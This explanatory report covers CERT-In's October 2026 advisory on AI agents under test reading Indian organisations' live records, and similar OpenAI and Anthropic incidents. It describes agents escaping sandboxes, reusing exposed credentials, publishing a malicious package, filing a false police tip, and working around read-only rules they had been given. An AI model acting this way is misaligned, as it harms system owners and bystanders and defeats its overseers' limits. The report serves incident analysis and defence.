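# AI agents under test in Indian organisations' live systems: the CERT-In advisory of October 2026

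## What India's cyber agency reported on 15 October 2026

On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that handles cyber incidents in India, reported that AI agents under test had entered the live systems of Indian organisations. The agents had read business records there, including personal data and confidential material. The companies that develop the AI models told CERT-In about the access after reviewing their own tests. None of the organisations had noticed it. CERT-In's advisory, CIAD-2026-0049, separately described a campaign in which criminals used freely available AI tools to attack Indian organisations for money.

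Similar incidents had already come to light in other countries. A Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), called this India's first official account of such incidents. CERT-In did not name the AI companies or the organisations, and according to The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), it did not say how many of either were involved.

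### The agency and its advisories

CERT-In works under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. It has operated since January 2004, according to Digital India's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (ICERT)*, and gets its powers from section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000. Indian Kanoon's *Section 70B(4) in The Information Technology Act, 2000* lists its functions, which include collecting and analysing information on cyber incidents, forecasting incidents, taking emergency measures, coordinating responses and issuing advisories.

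An advisory is a public notice that describes a threat and recommends defences. It is not binding; CERT-In imposes duties through directions, a separate instrument under the same section. Advisories are also fairly rare. PIB's *CERT-In* (2026), a background note from the government's press office, lists 65 advisories for 2025, compared with 1,530 alerts and 390 vulnerability notes, in a year when the agency handled more than 2.9 million incidents. Because advisories are written for people who have systems to protect, they tend to give more detail about what to fix than about what happened and who was involved.

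CERT-In rated the advisory, CIAD-2026-0049, Critical. The *OEM and technology providers guidelines* (2026), a document of 10 June 2026 on the Delhi government's IT website, define a Critical software flaw as one that scores 9.0 to 10.0 on the ten-point Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and a High one as one that scores 7.0 to 8.9. CIAD-2026-0049 can't be scored this way because it concerns a series of incidents rather than a single flaw, so its rating is best read as a statement of urgency.

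On 26 April 2026, CERT-In warned that the most advanced AI models could find software vulnerabilities and orchestrate multi-stage attacks with very little human help. It rated that warning High, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). The October advisory described things that agents had already done, and CERT-In rated it one step higher. Because the agency gave the whole document a single rating, outsiders can't tell whether the test agents or the criminals influenced it more.

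### Agents, evaluations and live systems

An AI agent is software built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task instead of only writing about it. A person gives it a goal, and the model writes a first command. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This cycle can repeat for hours without anyone having to approve each step. CERT-In defines an agent as a software system that can plan work on its own, issue commands, call on tools and act on the internet "over extended periods". *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, Australian government guidance from May 2026, also stresses that agents can plan and act "without requiring human intervention".

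Companies that develop models, which CERT-In calls AI model providers, test their agents to learn what they can do and how they behave. The tester sets a task, lets the agent work, records its steps and judges the outcome. Some tests take place in a sealed environment with invented data. Others give the agent a real internet connection, because a mock internet doesn't closely resemble the real one and because much of what customers will want from the agent requires a connection, such as looking up documentation, installing software or researching a subject. A developer who tests only in the sealed environment may misjudge how the agent will act once customers have it. However, a real connection also lets the agent reach everything else on the internet.

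CERT-In did not say what kind of tests led to the Indian cases. Reuters linked them to a debate over how AI companies test models with advanced hacking abilities, and Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) described agents that had strayed out of "safety tests". Either account may be right, but the agency's own phrase, "research and evaluation activity on the internet", is broader and would also cover an ordinary coding exercise.

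A live system is one in real use with real data, not a test copy. Task authorisation means the stated or implied limits on what an agent may do to complete its task. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find the flaw in a practice website. While searching a public code repository for hints, the agent finds a password to a real company's customer database and logs in. It has gone beyond its task authorisation, because the task concerned the practice site. It has also made what CERT-In calls unauthorised access, because the company never gave permission.

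Going beyond a task and entering a system without authorisation are separate faults. If the developer had told the agent to use the password, the agent would have kept within its task but still entered the company's system without authorisation. CERT-In reported that in the disclosed Indian cases the agents both went beyond their tasks and entered systems without authorisation.

### What the advisory contains

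The advisory is titled *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*, and its subtitle covers both "Unauthorized Access by Agents under Evaluation" and "Misuse of Open-Source Agentic AI Tools". In security writing, a vector is the means by which an attack arrives. CERT-In goes further in its first sentence, describing incidents "in which the attacker was an AI agent". That description fits the tests better than the criminal campaign, which CERT-In attributes to human attackers who used agents as tools. CERT-In does not suggest that anybody at the AI companies meant to attack an Indian organisation, and it uses the word "deliberately" when describing the criminals but not the tests.

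The first category covers incidents that the model providers disclosed. CERT-In wrote that it had recently received "multiple voluntary disclosures" from providers whose models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The agents got in with credentials (passwords, keys and the like) and connection settings exposed in application configuration and public code repositories, and through cloud roles that granted too much access. CERT-In described the agents only as reading data in these systems. It reported no altered records, damage or stolen money in these cases, although The Hacker News noted that CERT-In left open whether any of the data was copied or kept.

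Lower down in the advisory, among observations mostly about the criminals, CERT-In added a detail about the disclosed cases. It wrote that agents had been "re-deriving and re-using the same exposed credential in separate operations". If so, agents found their way to the same opening more than once.

The second category is a criminal campaign in which attackers used publicly available frameworks (software kits that run AI agents for security testing) against Indian organisations for financial gain. CERT-In found many deployments of these frameworks, some under new names, on infrastructure in several countries. It said the frameworks had cut the time between first entry and final impact from days to a few hours. The attackers ran several agents in parallel and returned within days, at greater scale, to victims who had repaired only part of the damage.

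All of the speed figures are about this campaign. CERT-In did not say how long the test agents took or how long they stayed. Press accounts that do not separate the two categories can give the impression that agents under evaluation moved through Indian companies' systems within hours, which CERT-In did not report.

CERT-In said the agents got in through the same kind of weakness in both categories. It called these weaknesses conventional: exposed keys, forgotten interfaces and overly broad permissions of a sort that human intruders have exploited for years.

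CERT-In said its information came from voluntary disclosures by the providers, its own forensic analysis of suspicious activity, and its own threat hunting, which means searching for signs of intrusion before anyone has raised an alarm. It is only partly clear which source each incident came from. Every case in the first category came from a provider's disclosure. CERT-In listed the criminal campaign under threat hunting. It listed no category under forensic analysis, which may have supplied the observations on speed and repeat attacks or contributed to the threat hunting.

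The two halves of the advisory draw on different sources, which affects how far each can be relied on. CERT-In investigated the criminal campaign itself. For the test cases, it repeated what the companies had told it and did not say whether it had checked their accounts against the victims' records.

The advisory is also imprecise about detection. CERT-In wrote in the introduction that the affected organisations "could not detect the unauthorized access on their own", without distinguishing between the categories. It made the stronger claim, that none of them detected the access and that the provider revealed it in every case, only about the disclosed cases. Some of the criminals' victims must have found out somehow, because they attempted repairs.

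### "Exceeded the authorization" and "rogue"

CERT-In's main statement about the test cases is that the models' actions "exceeded the authorization of their assigned tasks". The Reuters headline attributed the words "rogue" and "broke into" to the government, but CERT-In used neither in describing the incidents. The body of the Reuters story does quote the agency's phrase. The headline of Jagran's Hindi report on the advisory (2026) used an idiom for breaking in that comes from the hole a burglar makes in a wall.

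"Rogue" implies that an agent escaped its developer's control or acted against its instructions. CERT-In's wording is compatible with that, but equally with other explanations, for example a task description that didn't say where to stop, or a test set-up with an open internet connection that nobody had thought hard about. Calling an agent rogue blames the agent, whereas saying it exceeded its authorisation leads readers to ask who set the limits and how clearly.

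The agents had no permission from the systems' owners, so "broke into" is accurate in that sense, but it misleadingly suggests that they forced their way past a barrier. CERT-In described credentials that the organisations had left where outsiders could find them, and cloud roles that let in more users than they should have. Using a stranger's password is still an intrusion, but a company that thinks its defences were forced will look for the wrong fix.

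The milder verb "reached", as in agents that reached live systems, also has a weakness. It comes from the sentence in which CERT-In relays what the providers stated, and the providers had every reason to choose a gentle word. In its own summary, the agency wrote of "unauthorized access". *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026), a Press Trust of India story published by The New Indian Express, has an even softer headline. Agents access confidential data every day with permission, and only the first sentence of the story makes clear that these agents had none.

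Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) wrongly reported that "most" of the companies had no idea of the breach. For the disclosed cases, CERT-In said that none of them knew. The newspaper also said the agents had "targeted" companies, which implies that the agents chose them, but CERT-In did not say how the test agents came upon the organisations whose records they read.

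### From July to November 2026

CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) had already given general advice in May, before the first of the events below.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models breached a start-up during testing | The Straits Times |
| September | Google's threat intelligence group reports that attackers used AI agents to harvest thousands of credentials in under six hours | The Hacker News |
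| 9 October | CERT-In warns of attacks on digital lenders, payment providers and other financial firms | The Hacker News |
| 15 October | CERT-In issues CIAD-2026-0049 late on a Thursday night | Business Standard |
| 16 October | Indian and foreign media report the advisory; Reuters counts at least four cases that Anthropic has disclosed in 2026 of its models hacking external systems, and notes OpenAI's apology for an agent that hacked an Australian government website | The Straits Times |
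| By 6 November | CERT-In adds guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems to its website | CERT-In |

A separate warning, issued on 9 October, describes attacks in which thieves stole the keys to payment interfaces and called those interfaces directly to move money into mule accounts, which criminals use to pass stolen funds along. The Hacker News reported that AI-assisted tools may have played a part, and that CERT-In has not said whether those thefts are connected to the criminal campaign in CIAD-2026-0049.

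## Earlier intrusions by AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic

CERT-In published no step-by-step record of the Indian cases. The best evidence of what such an incident looks like comes from two American companies, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), which have described their own. Both disclosed in 2026 that agents under evaluation had entered other organisations' live systems.

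No public information links these incidents to the Indian ones. The Hindu found no mention of unauthorised access to Indian systems in the leading AI companies' official statements, according to Yoko Deshmukh's Japanese translation of its article (2026). The agents that read Indian records may have come from OpenAI, Anthropic or other companies.

Much of the detail comes from the companies that ran the tests. They are the best-informed sources because they keep transcripts of what each agent wrote and did, but they also have reputations to protect. For the Hugging Face and Australian incidents, the victim or the government has also given its own account.

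### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts an online library of models, datasets and code for AI researchers. OpenAI later published a long technical report on the incident and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that normally restrict hacking by customers. A research prototype, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release, carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. The test was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, or sealed environment, but on 8 July agents got around the controls and reached the internet.

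OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but only inside the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents in several test runs went there because the site seemed likely to hold material for their tasks, perhaps including the solutions.

On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Over the next three days agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get deeper into them. They ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle the company's datasets. Less than 13 hours after taking over the first process, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

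Agents downloaded four private code repositories, collected keys to Hugging Face's internal services and copied private data. Two of the files they took belonged to CyberGym, another hacking test, and the larger one, at 731 megabytes, came from a user's account. Some private material became public, for example when an agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. One agent also edited a private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's software, but the change never reached the live product.

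The agents also reached systems outside Hugging Face. They stored stolen material in an account belonging to a user of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal's cloud platform. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised the platform itself.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

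On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI's research systems set off an investigation that led to the files in the Organization 1 account, which included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

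OpenAI had received warnings before the agents reached the internet on 8 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning within its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test, and those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took the service offline, made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

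A smaller incident in May was perhaps closer to what CERT-In described. An agent in an ordinary training run, not a hacking test, couldn't find a protein database file it needed, so it searched Hugging Face for the file using a stranger's access token. The token was already exposed in public, and using it took no special skill.

Hugging Face responded mildly once it knew the source of the breach. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and said that his company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said in a Fortune (2026) article that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously while it worked out what it could do. When OpenAI came forward, it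 was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before the incident became public, The Washington Post reported, citing a person familiar with the situation. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the opportunities and risks the incident had shown. Five weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government website, but OpenAI had not yet discovered that intrusion when the notice was published.

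### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. Only about one run in 23,500 was involved, so a tester who read a few hundred transcripts would very probably have found nothing. Anthropic published the results on 30 July.

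The task in each case was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Fortune (2026) attributed this to a misconfiguration by Irregular, a company that helped run the tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, which divides the blame more evenly. OpenAI's agents had got past a barrier to leave their test, but Anthropic's did not have to.

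The models then attacked real systems while looking for fictional ones. They used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. In the most serious case, the invented target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from that company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live production data. Anthropic said this was the only one of the three incidents in which the model kept attacking after apparent evidence that the target was real.

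In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. The package ran on 15 real systems before it was removed, according to maxrave.dev's *Anthropic says Claude reached real systems during three cybersecurity evaluation incidents*. It could have harmed anyone who installed it, including people unconnected to the exercise and companies that had secured their own systems.

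Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos wrote that the earliest of the three intrusions dated from April and that Anthropic learned of it by reading its own transcripts. It therefore went undiscovered for about three months. Maxrave.dev reported that Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and then notified its partner and the affected organisations. Anthropic had not named those organisations by late September, so the public has only Anthropic's account of what happened to them.

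On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a fourth incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Unlike in the July cases, the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In all four cases the testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards.

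These are probably the four instances that Reuters counted in October, since there are four of them and each involves a model acting against outside systems. The British case shows that a model's developer isn't always the one running the test when something goes wrong. If CERT-In relies on model providers to report accidents, it might never hear of an outside tester's.

Anthropic invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to conduct a review. According to Anthropic's own assessment of the cases, the initial agreement runs for eight weeks and lets METR read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and talk to staff, who may share confidential information. The assessment also looks at why the models acted as they did.

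On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model under test had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through an online form. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry Over Agents' Access* (2026). The model did not break into anything, because anyone can fill in a tip form. A list of intrusions would therefore omit the incident, even though the tip reached a live system with real consequences.

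### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had an agent research public spending in one part of the country, according to Deshmukh's translation. When the agent ran into an obstacle, it took unauthorised steps and entered a non-public part of a government website.

The website was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the intrusion happened on 18 June, according to Suo Yanqi's Chinese round-up of foreign press reports (2026). The agent got past a block, opened both public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Investigators had found no evidence of access to personal data, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting (2026). Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, described the portal as containing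 private information but reported that nobody's medical records were opened.

OpenAI discovered the access during a wider review of its training and evaluation activity, which it began after the Hugging Face breach. It knew of the suspected intrusions by mid-August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, when it emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give a full account, but later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

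Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on 23 September, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. He said there had been no broader compromise of the government's network, but called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and criticised the delay and the choice of inbox. He also had what he described as a very frank call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who acknowledged problems with the company's procedures. The government brought in its cyber agencies to investigate and began considering new laws and possible law enforcement action.

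OpenAI apologised on 29 September for the June intrusion into an Australian government website. It promised money for cyber defences and a local task force to respond to incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), which called the intrusion the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. On 6 October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee. He said OpenAI's models had "accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not directed to".

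He used the plural because Medicare was one of several cases. OpenAI's agents had also affected the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI disclosed another incident, at the New South Wales parks and wildlife service, and Bot Mutiny has reported on six Australian government sites in all. OpenAI at first left out the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare because the agent's actions there "seemed consistent with public access" and so did not meet its criterion for disclosure. With a criterion like this, the provider decides which incidents a government hears about. CERT-In has not said what criteria the companies used to decide what to report in India.

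Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised interaction between its models and Australian government systems. He could not say whether customers had used Claude on such systems, because Anthropic's "zero data retention" policy means it does not keep the records.

### Reports from other countries

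Bot Mutiny's *CERT-In Says AI Agents Read Personal Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) links to a TechCrunch story that called India the latest country to report rogue agent activity. The list of such countries depends on whose reports count, because the government told the public in Australia and India, while OpenAI did so in the United States.

In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several American government websites "in unexpected ways", as the Associated Press summarised it in *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (SecurityWeek, 2026). The incidents involved the education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They happened without OpenAI's knowledge, according to *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (The Irish Times, 2026).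 They were less serious than the Medicare case. Smalley and Greig reported that agents tried and failed to break into the Department of Education's website, and copied SEC data that was already public. OpenAI said it had found no unauthorised access at the SEC or at the Census Bureau, part of the commerce department.

Transluce, an outside research group that studies AI behaviour, identified previously undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) adds that the agents had been probing data providers for security flaws during routine tasks, so the behaviour was not limited to models that had been asked to hack.

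Asymmetric Security, a start-up that investigates digital intrusions, studied activity between March and 20 September and found that OpenAI's agents had taken data from 55 websites. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) lists the FBI's crime data site, the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency among them. Most of the data was public, but the investigators also saw agents trying to create accounts and find exposed configuration files. CERT-In said agents in India had found credentials in configuration, among other places. The similarity may point to a link, but searching configuration files is too common to identify whose agents were involved in India.

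Two other reports concern bodies outside the United States. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, reported that OpenAI's agents allegedly scanned a United Nations data hub that often in three months. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that agents also used a German wiki as a message board and that OpenAI said nothing about it for weeks. Neither incident is a close parallel to India, because scanning a site or posting messages on it differs from reading its private records.

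By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Some of them could be Indian, but no one has said so publicly. With so many organisations notified, the list of countries known so far is probably incomplete.

On this evidence, India appears to be the second country, after Australia, whose national government has announced that agents under test entered systems there without authorisation. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported an incident, but it was the one running the test. India has not named the companies or the victims, whereas Australia named the company and several of the websites. India's announcement is new in that CERT-In received disclosures from more than one provider, while OpenAI was the only company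 involved in the government website cases in the Australian and American reports.

*What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the response to the Indian cases an early test of whether India and the United States can manage the risks of advanced AI together.

### The known cases beside the Indian ones

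Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July led to most of the later discoveries. OpenAI's disclosure followed within days and prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI's wider review then found the Australian Medicare access. Yet the Hugging Face breach was the most recent of these intrusions. The Medicare access had happened in June and the first of Anthropic's cases in April, but neither had been discovered when Hugging Face made its announcement.

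The internal reviews that uncovered the Indian cases may have been part of the same wave of checks, which would explain why several disclosures reached CERT-In at around the same time. Nobody has confirmed this, and the agency has not said when the agents accessed the systems.

The Medicare case is probably the most useful comparison, because the agent had an ordinary research task and ended up in records that the owner had not meant to publish. CERT-In's broad description of the Indian tests would cover such a task. But the Medicare agent got past a block, while the agents in India used credentials and permissions that the organisations had left open. In that respect the Indian cases are closer to Anthropic's, which involved weak passwords and missing logins, and to the early stages of the Hugging Face breach. CERT-In also reported that agents read personal data, whereas investigators had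 found no evidence of this in the Medicare case.

The table leaves out the British test, for which neither the systems affected nor the data involved is public.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three July disclosures | Australian Medicare portal | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | More than one, all unnamed |
| Assigned task | Hacking test in a sandbox | Hacking exercises against fictional targets | Research on public spending | Unknown, beyond "research and evaluation activity on the internet" |
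| Time of access | July 2026 | From April 2026 | 18 June 2026 | Unknown |
| What agents reached | Production servers and private code | Real systems of three organisations | Non-public part of a government website | Live systems of an unknown number of organisations |
| Data involved | Credentials, four code repositories, private datasets | Several hundred rows of production data in the most serious case | Non-public files; no evidence of access to personal data | Business records, including personal data and confidential material |
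| Known changes | Edits to a private code repository; private data copied to public pages | Malicious package ran on 15 systems | New files on an internal server | CERT-In reported none |
| Who found it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, in a review | OpenAI, in a review | The providers, in internal reviews |
| Whom the provider told | Hugging Face, on 20 July | Its testing partner and the affected organisations | The Australian government, on 10 September | CERT-In, on unknown dates |
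| First public announcement | Hugging Face, 16 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Prime Minister Albanese, 23 September | CERT-In, 15 October |
| Sources | OpenAI; The Record | Fortune; Tarre; maxrave.dev; McKerchar | Smalley and Greig; Deshmukh; Suo; InternetUA | CERT-In; The Straits Times |

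## Why AI agents go beyond their assigned tasks

CERT-In did not explain why the agents in the Indian cases went beyond their tasks. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 help narrow down the possible reasons. In most of them, researchers gave agents ordinary work that could be done by a forbidden shortcut and counted how often the agents took it. The rate ranged from almost never to almost always, depending on the task, the model, the wording of the instructions and the software around the model.

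### How a limit can fail

An agent works towards a goal by planning, acting and then planning again based on the result. The surrounding software adds each result to the text that the model reads before its next step. This loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or the software stops the loop.

A limit can fail at any of these points. The person may leave it out of the goal, since nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. The model may interpret it too narrowly while planning, or give it less weight than the goal. The software may run a command without checking whether the task covers it. A result can also create options that nobody considered when writing the goal. For example, an agent that finds a password in a file can enter systems it couldn't enter before, and its next plan may include them.

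In a conventional computer system, an administrator sets out what each user may do and the system refuses everything else. An agent gets much of its authority from a few sentences of instructions, so it can be technically able to do far more than those instructions cover. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such instructions are often ambiguous. In one of the paper's tests, a user asked an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace. The agent went on to search a home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file there, though each step could have seemed like part of the same search.

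The software around the model can reduce how often an agent exceeds its task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models inside four coding products and counted actions the user had not authorised, such as deleting a backup of passwords during a tidy-up. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which the researchers describe as asking before it continues. A company that reports only the model it was testing therefore leaves out much of what determined the agent's behaviour.

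### An invented example

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compile the monthly passenger numbers that six bus companies published for 2025. The agent finds five companies' figures on public web pages. While looking for the sixth company's figures, it opens that company's public code repository and reads a configuration file that contains a database key. It then finds the company's statistics page, which requires a login.

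| What the agent does | Does the instruction permit it? |
|---|---|
| Reads public web pages | Yes, because the researcher asked for published figures |
| Opens the public code repository | Probably. The researcher named no sources, and anyone can read the repository |
| Reads the file containing the key | The instruction leaves this unsaid. The agent has learned a secret but has not yet used it |
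| Reaches the login page | Yes, but the page is a sign that the company has not published what lies behind it |
| Uses the key to open the database | No. The agent crosses the line here |
| Adds the figures to its table | No. The task looks complete, but the table now contains private data |

Using the key exceeds the agent's task authorisation, because the researcher asked only for published figures. It is also unauthorised access, because the bus company never agreed to let the agent in. The agent could have stayed within its task by delivering five sets of figures with a note about the missing one, or by asking the researcher what to do. The researcher may see only a complete table unless the agent mentions that it used the key.

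The word "published" limited the researcher's request to public data. If the researcher had asked only for the companies' passenger numbers, nothing in the instruction would have ruled out private data. Using the key would still have been unauthorised access, but the agent would have had to infer the limit on its task from common sense.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as phoning an airport when nobody asked for a call, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget. The bus example is mainly data overreach, and so are the Indian cases as CERT-In described them.

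### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues covered the widest range of everyday work. They collected 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions and developed them into 286 tasks in ten fields, including office work, travel, finance and healthcare. For each task, they specified in advance which actions were out of bounds. The agent could still take those actions, but it could also finish the task without them.

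The tests covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3, each with three kinds of agent software and two levels of reasoning effort. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, software and effort to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

Agents overstepped their tasks more often under ordinary pressure than when someone had planted malicious instructions in their working material, which is a well-known danger. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% of runs with planted instructions.

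Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, in 14.0% of runs against 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, although it held when the researchers adjusted for the model, the software and the field of work. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask less often when acting than their own judgments suggest they should. It also cites the AgentBoundary benchmark, in which models were good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refused permitted ones that looked risky. Models can evidently recognise many limits but are less reliable at stopping for them in the middle of a task.

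The experiment closest to the bus example is in Lim and Neo's *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had another AI model play the user from there. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to submit some code. The agent's own credential failed, but a colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often, and in one session it wrote in its reasoning that "switching accounts might be risky" before switching accounts.

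These rates probably understate how often agents act this way when they find a credential, because in some sessions the agent never came across it. They are far higher than the rate of one run in about 23,500 that Anthropic found in its review of past tests. The figures are not directly comparable, since Lim and Neo tried to make sure the agent would come across a credential in every session, whereas most of Anthropic's runs probably offered no such opportunity.

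### Four explanations and the evidence for each

Four explanations could account for an agent entering a live system during a test. They can overlap within a single run.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated the limits | The instructions are silent about private systems, and a clear rule stops the behaviour | The agent breaks a rule that it had in front of it |
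| Training rewarded finishing the task | Training records show high scores for runs that used forbidden shortcuts | Models trained without such rewards overstep just as often |
| The agent took a live system for part of an exercise | The instructions describe a simulation, and the transcript treats the target as fictional | The agent carries on after clear signs that the target is real |
| The test itself called for hacking | The task was to break into something | Agents do the same during ordinary research or office work |

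Agents targeted real people and organisations during the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes this to a combination of the agent's persistence, a difficult task, open internet access and the lack of an instruction against such behaviour. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of bounds. But AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed, so the mistake was not the whole cause.

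#### Unstated limits

Qu and colleagues tested this explanation with 76 pairs of scenarios that were identical except that one version in each pair spelled out what the user consented to. Removing that passage raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points for each of the three models they tested in Claude Code. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. The effect was much smaller in a larger set of scenarios where the researchers also varied several other features. For GLM-4.6, it fell from about 17 points to 2.6. Clear limits therefore reduce overstepping, but how much depends on the situation.

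Lim and Neo found a stronger effect when the agent needed to edit a file that the computer reported as read-only. Each of the three models got around the restriction in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, often by changing the file's permissions. A read-only error can look like a fault to repair, so the researchers repeated the test with a written rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never bypassed the restriction, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one of them, its reasoning included both a description of the rule as "a hard constraint" and the sentence "I need to work around it."

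An agent can treat a login page, like a locked file, as a boundary or as an obstacle to getting the answer. Test designers don't always see the need for a rule. AISI, for example, had not told its agents to avoid social engineering, which means tricking people into helping with an attack. It explained that the need for such instructions had not been clear with models whose training was meant to make them behave well.

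#### Training that rewards finishing

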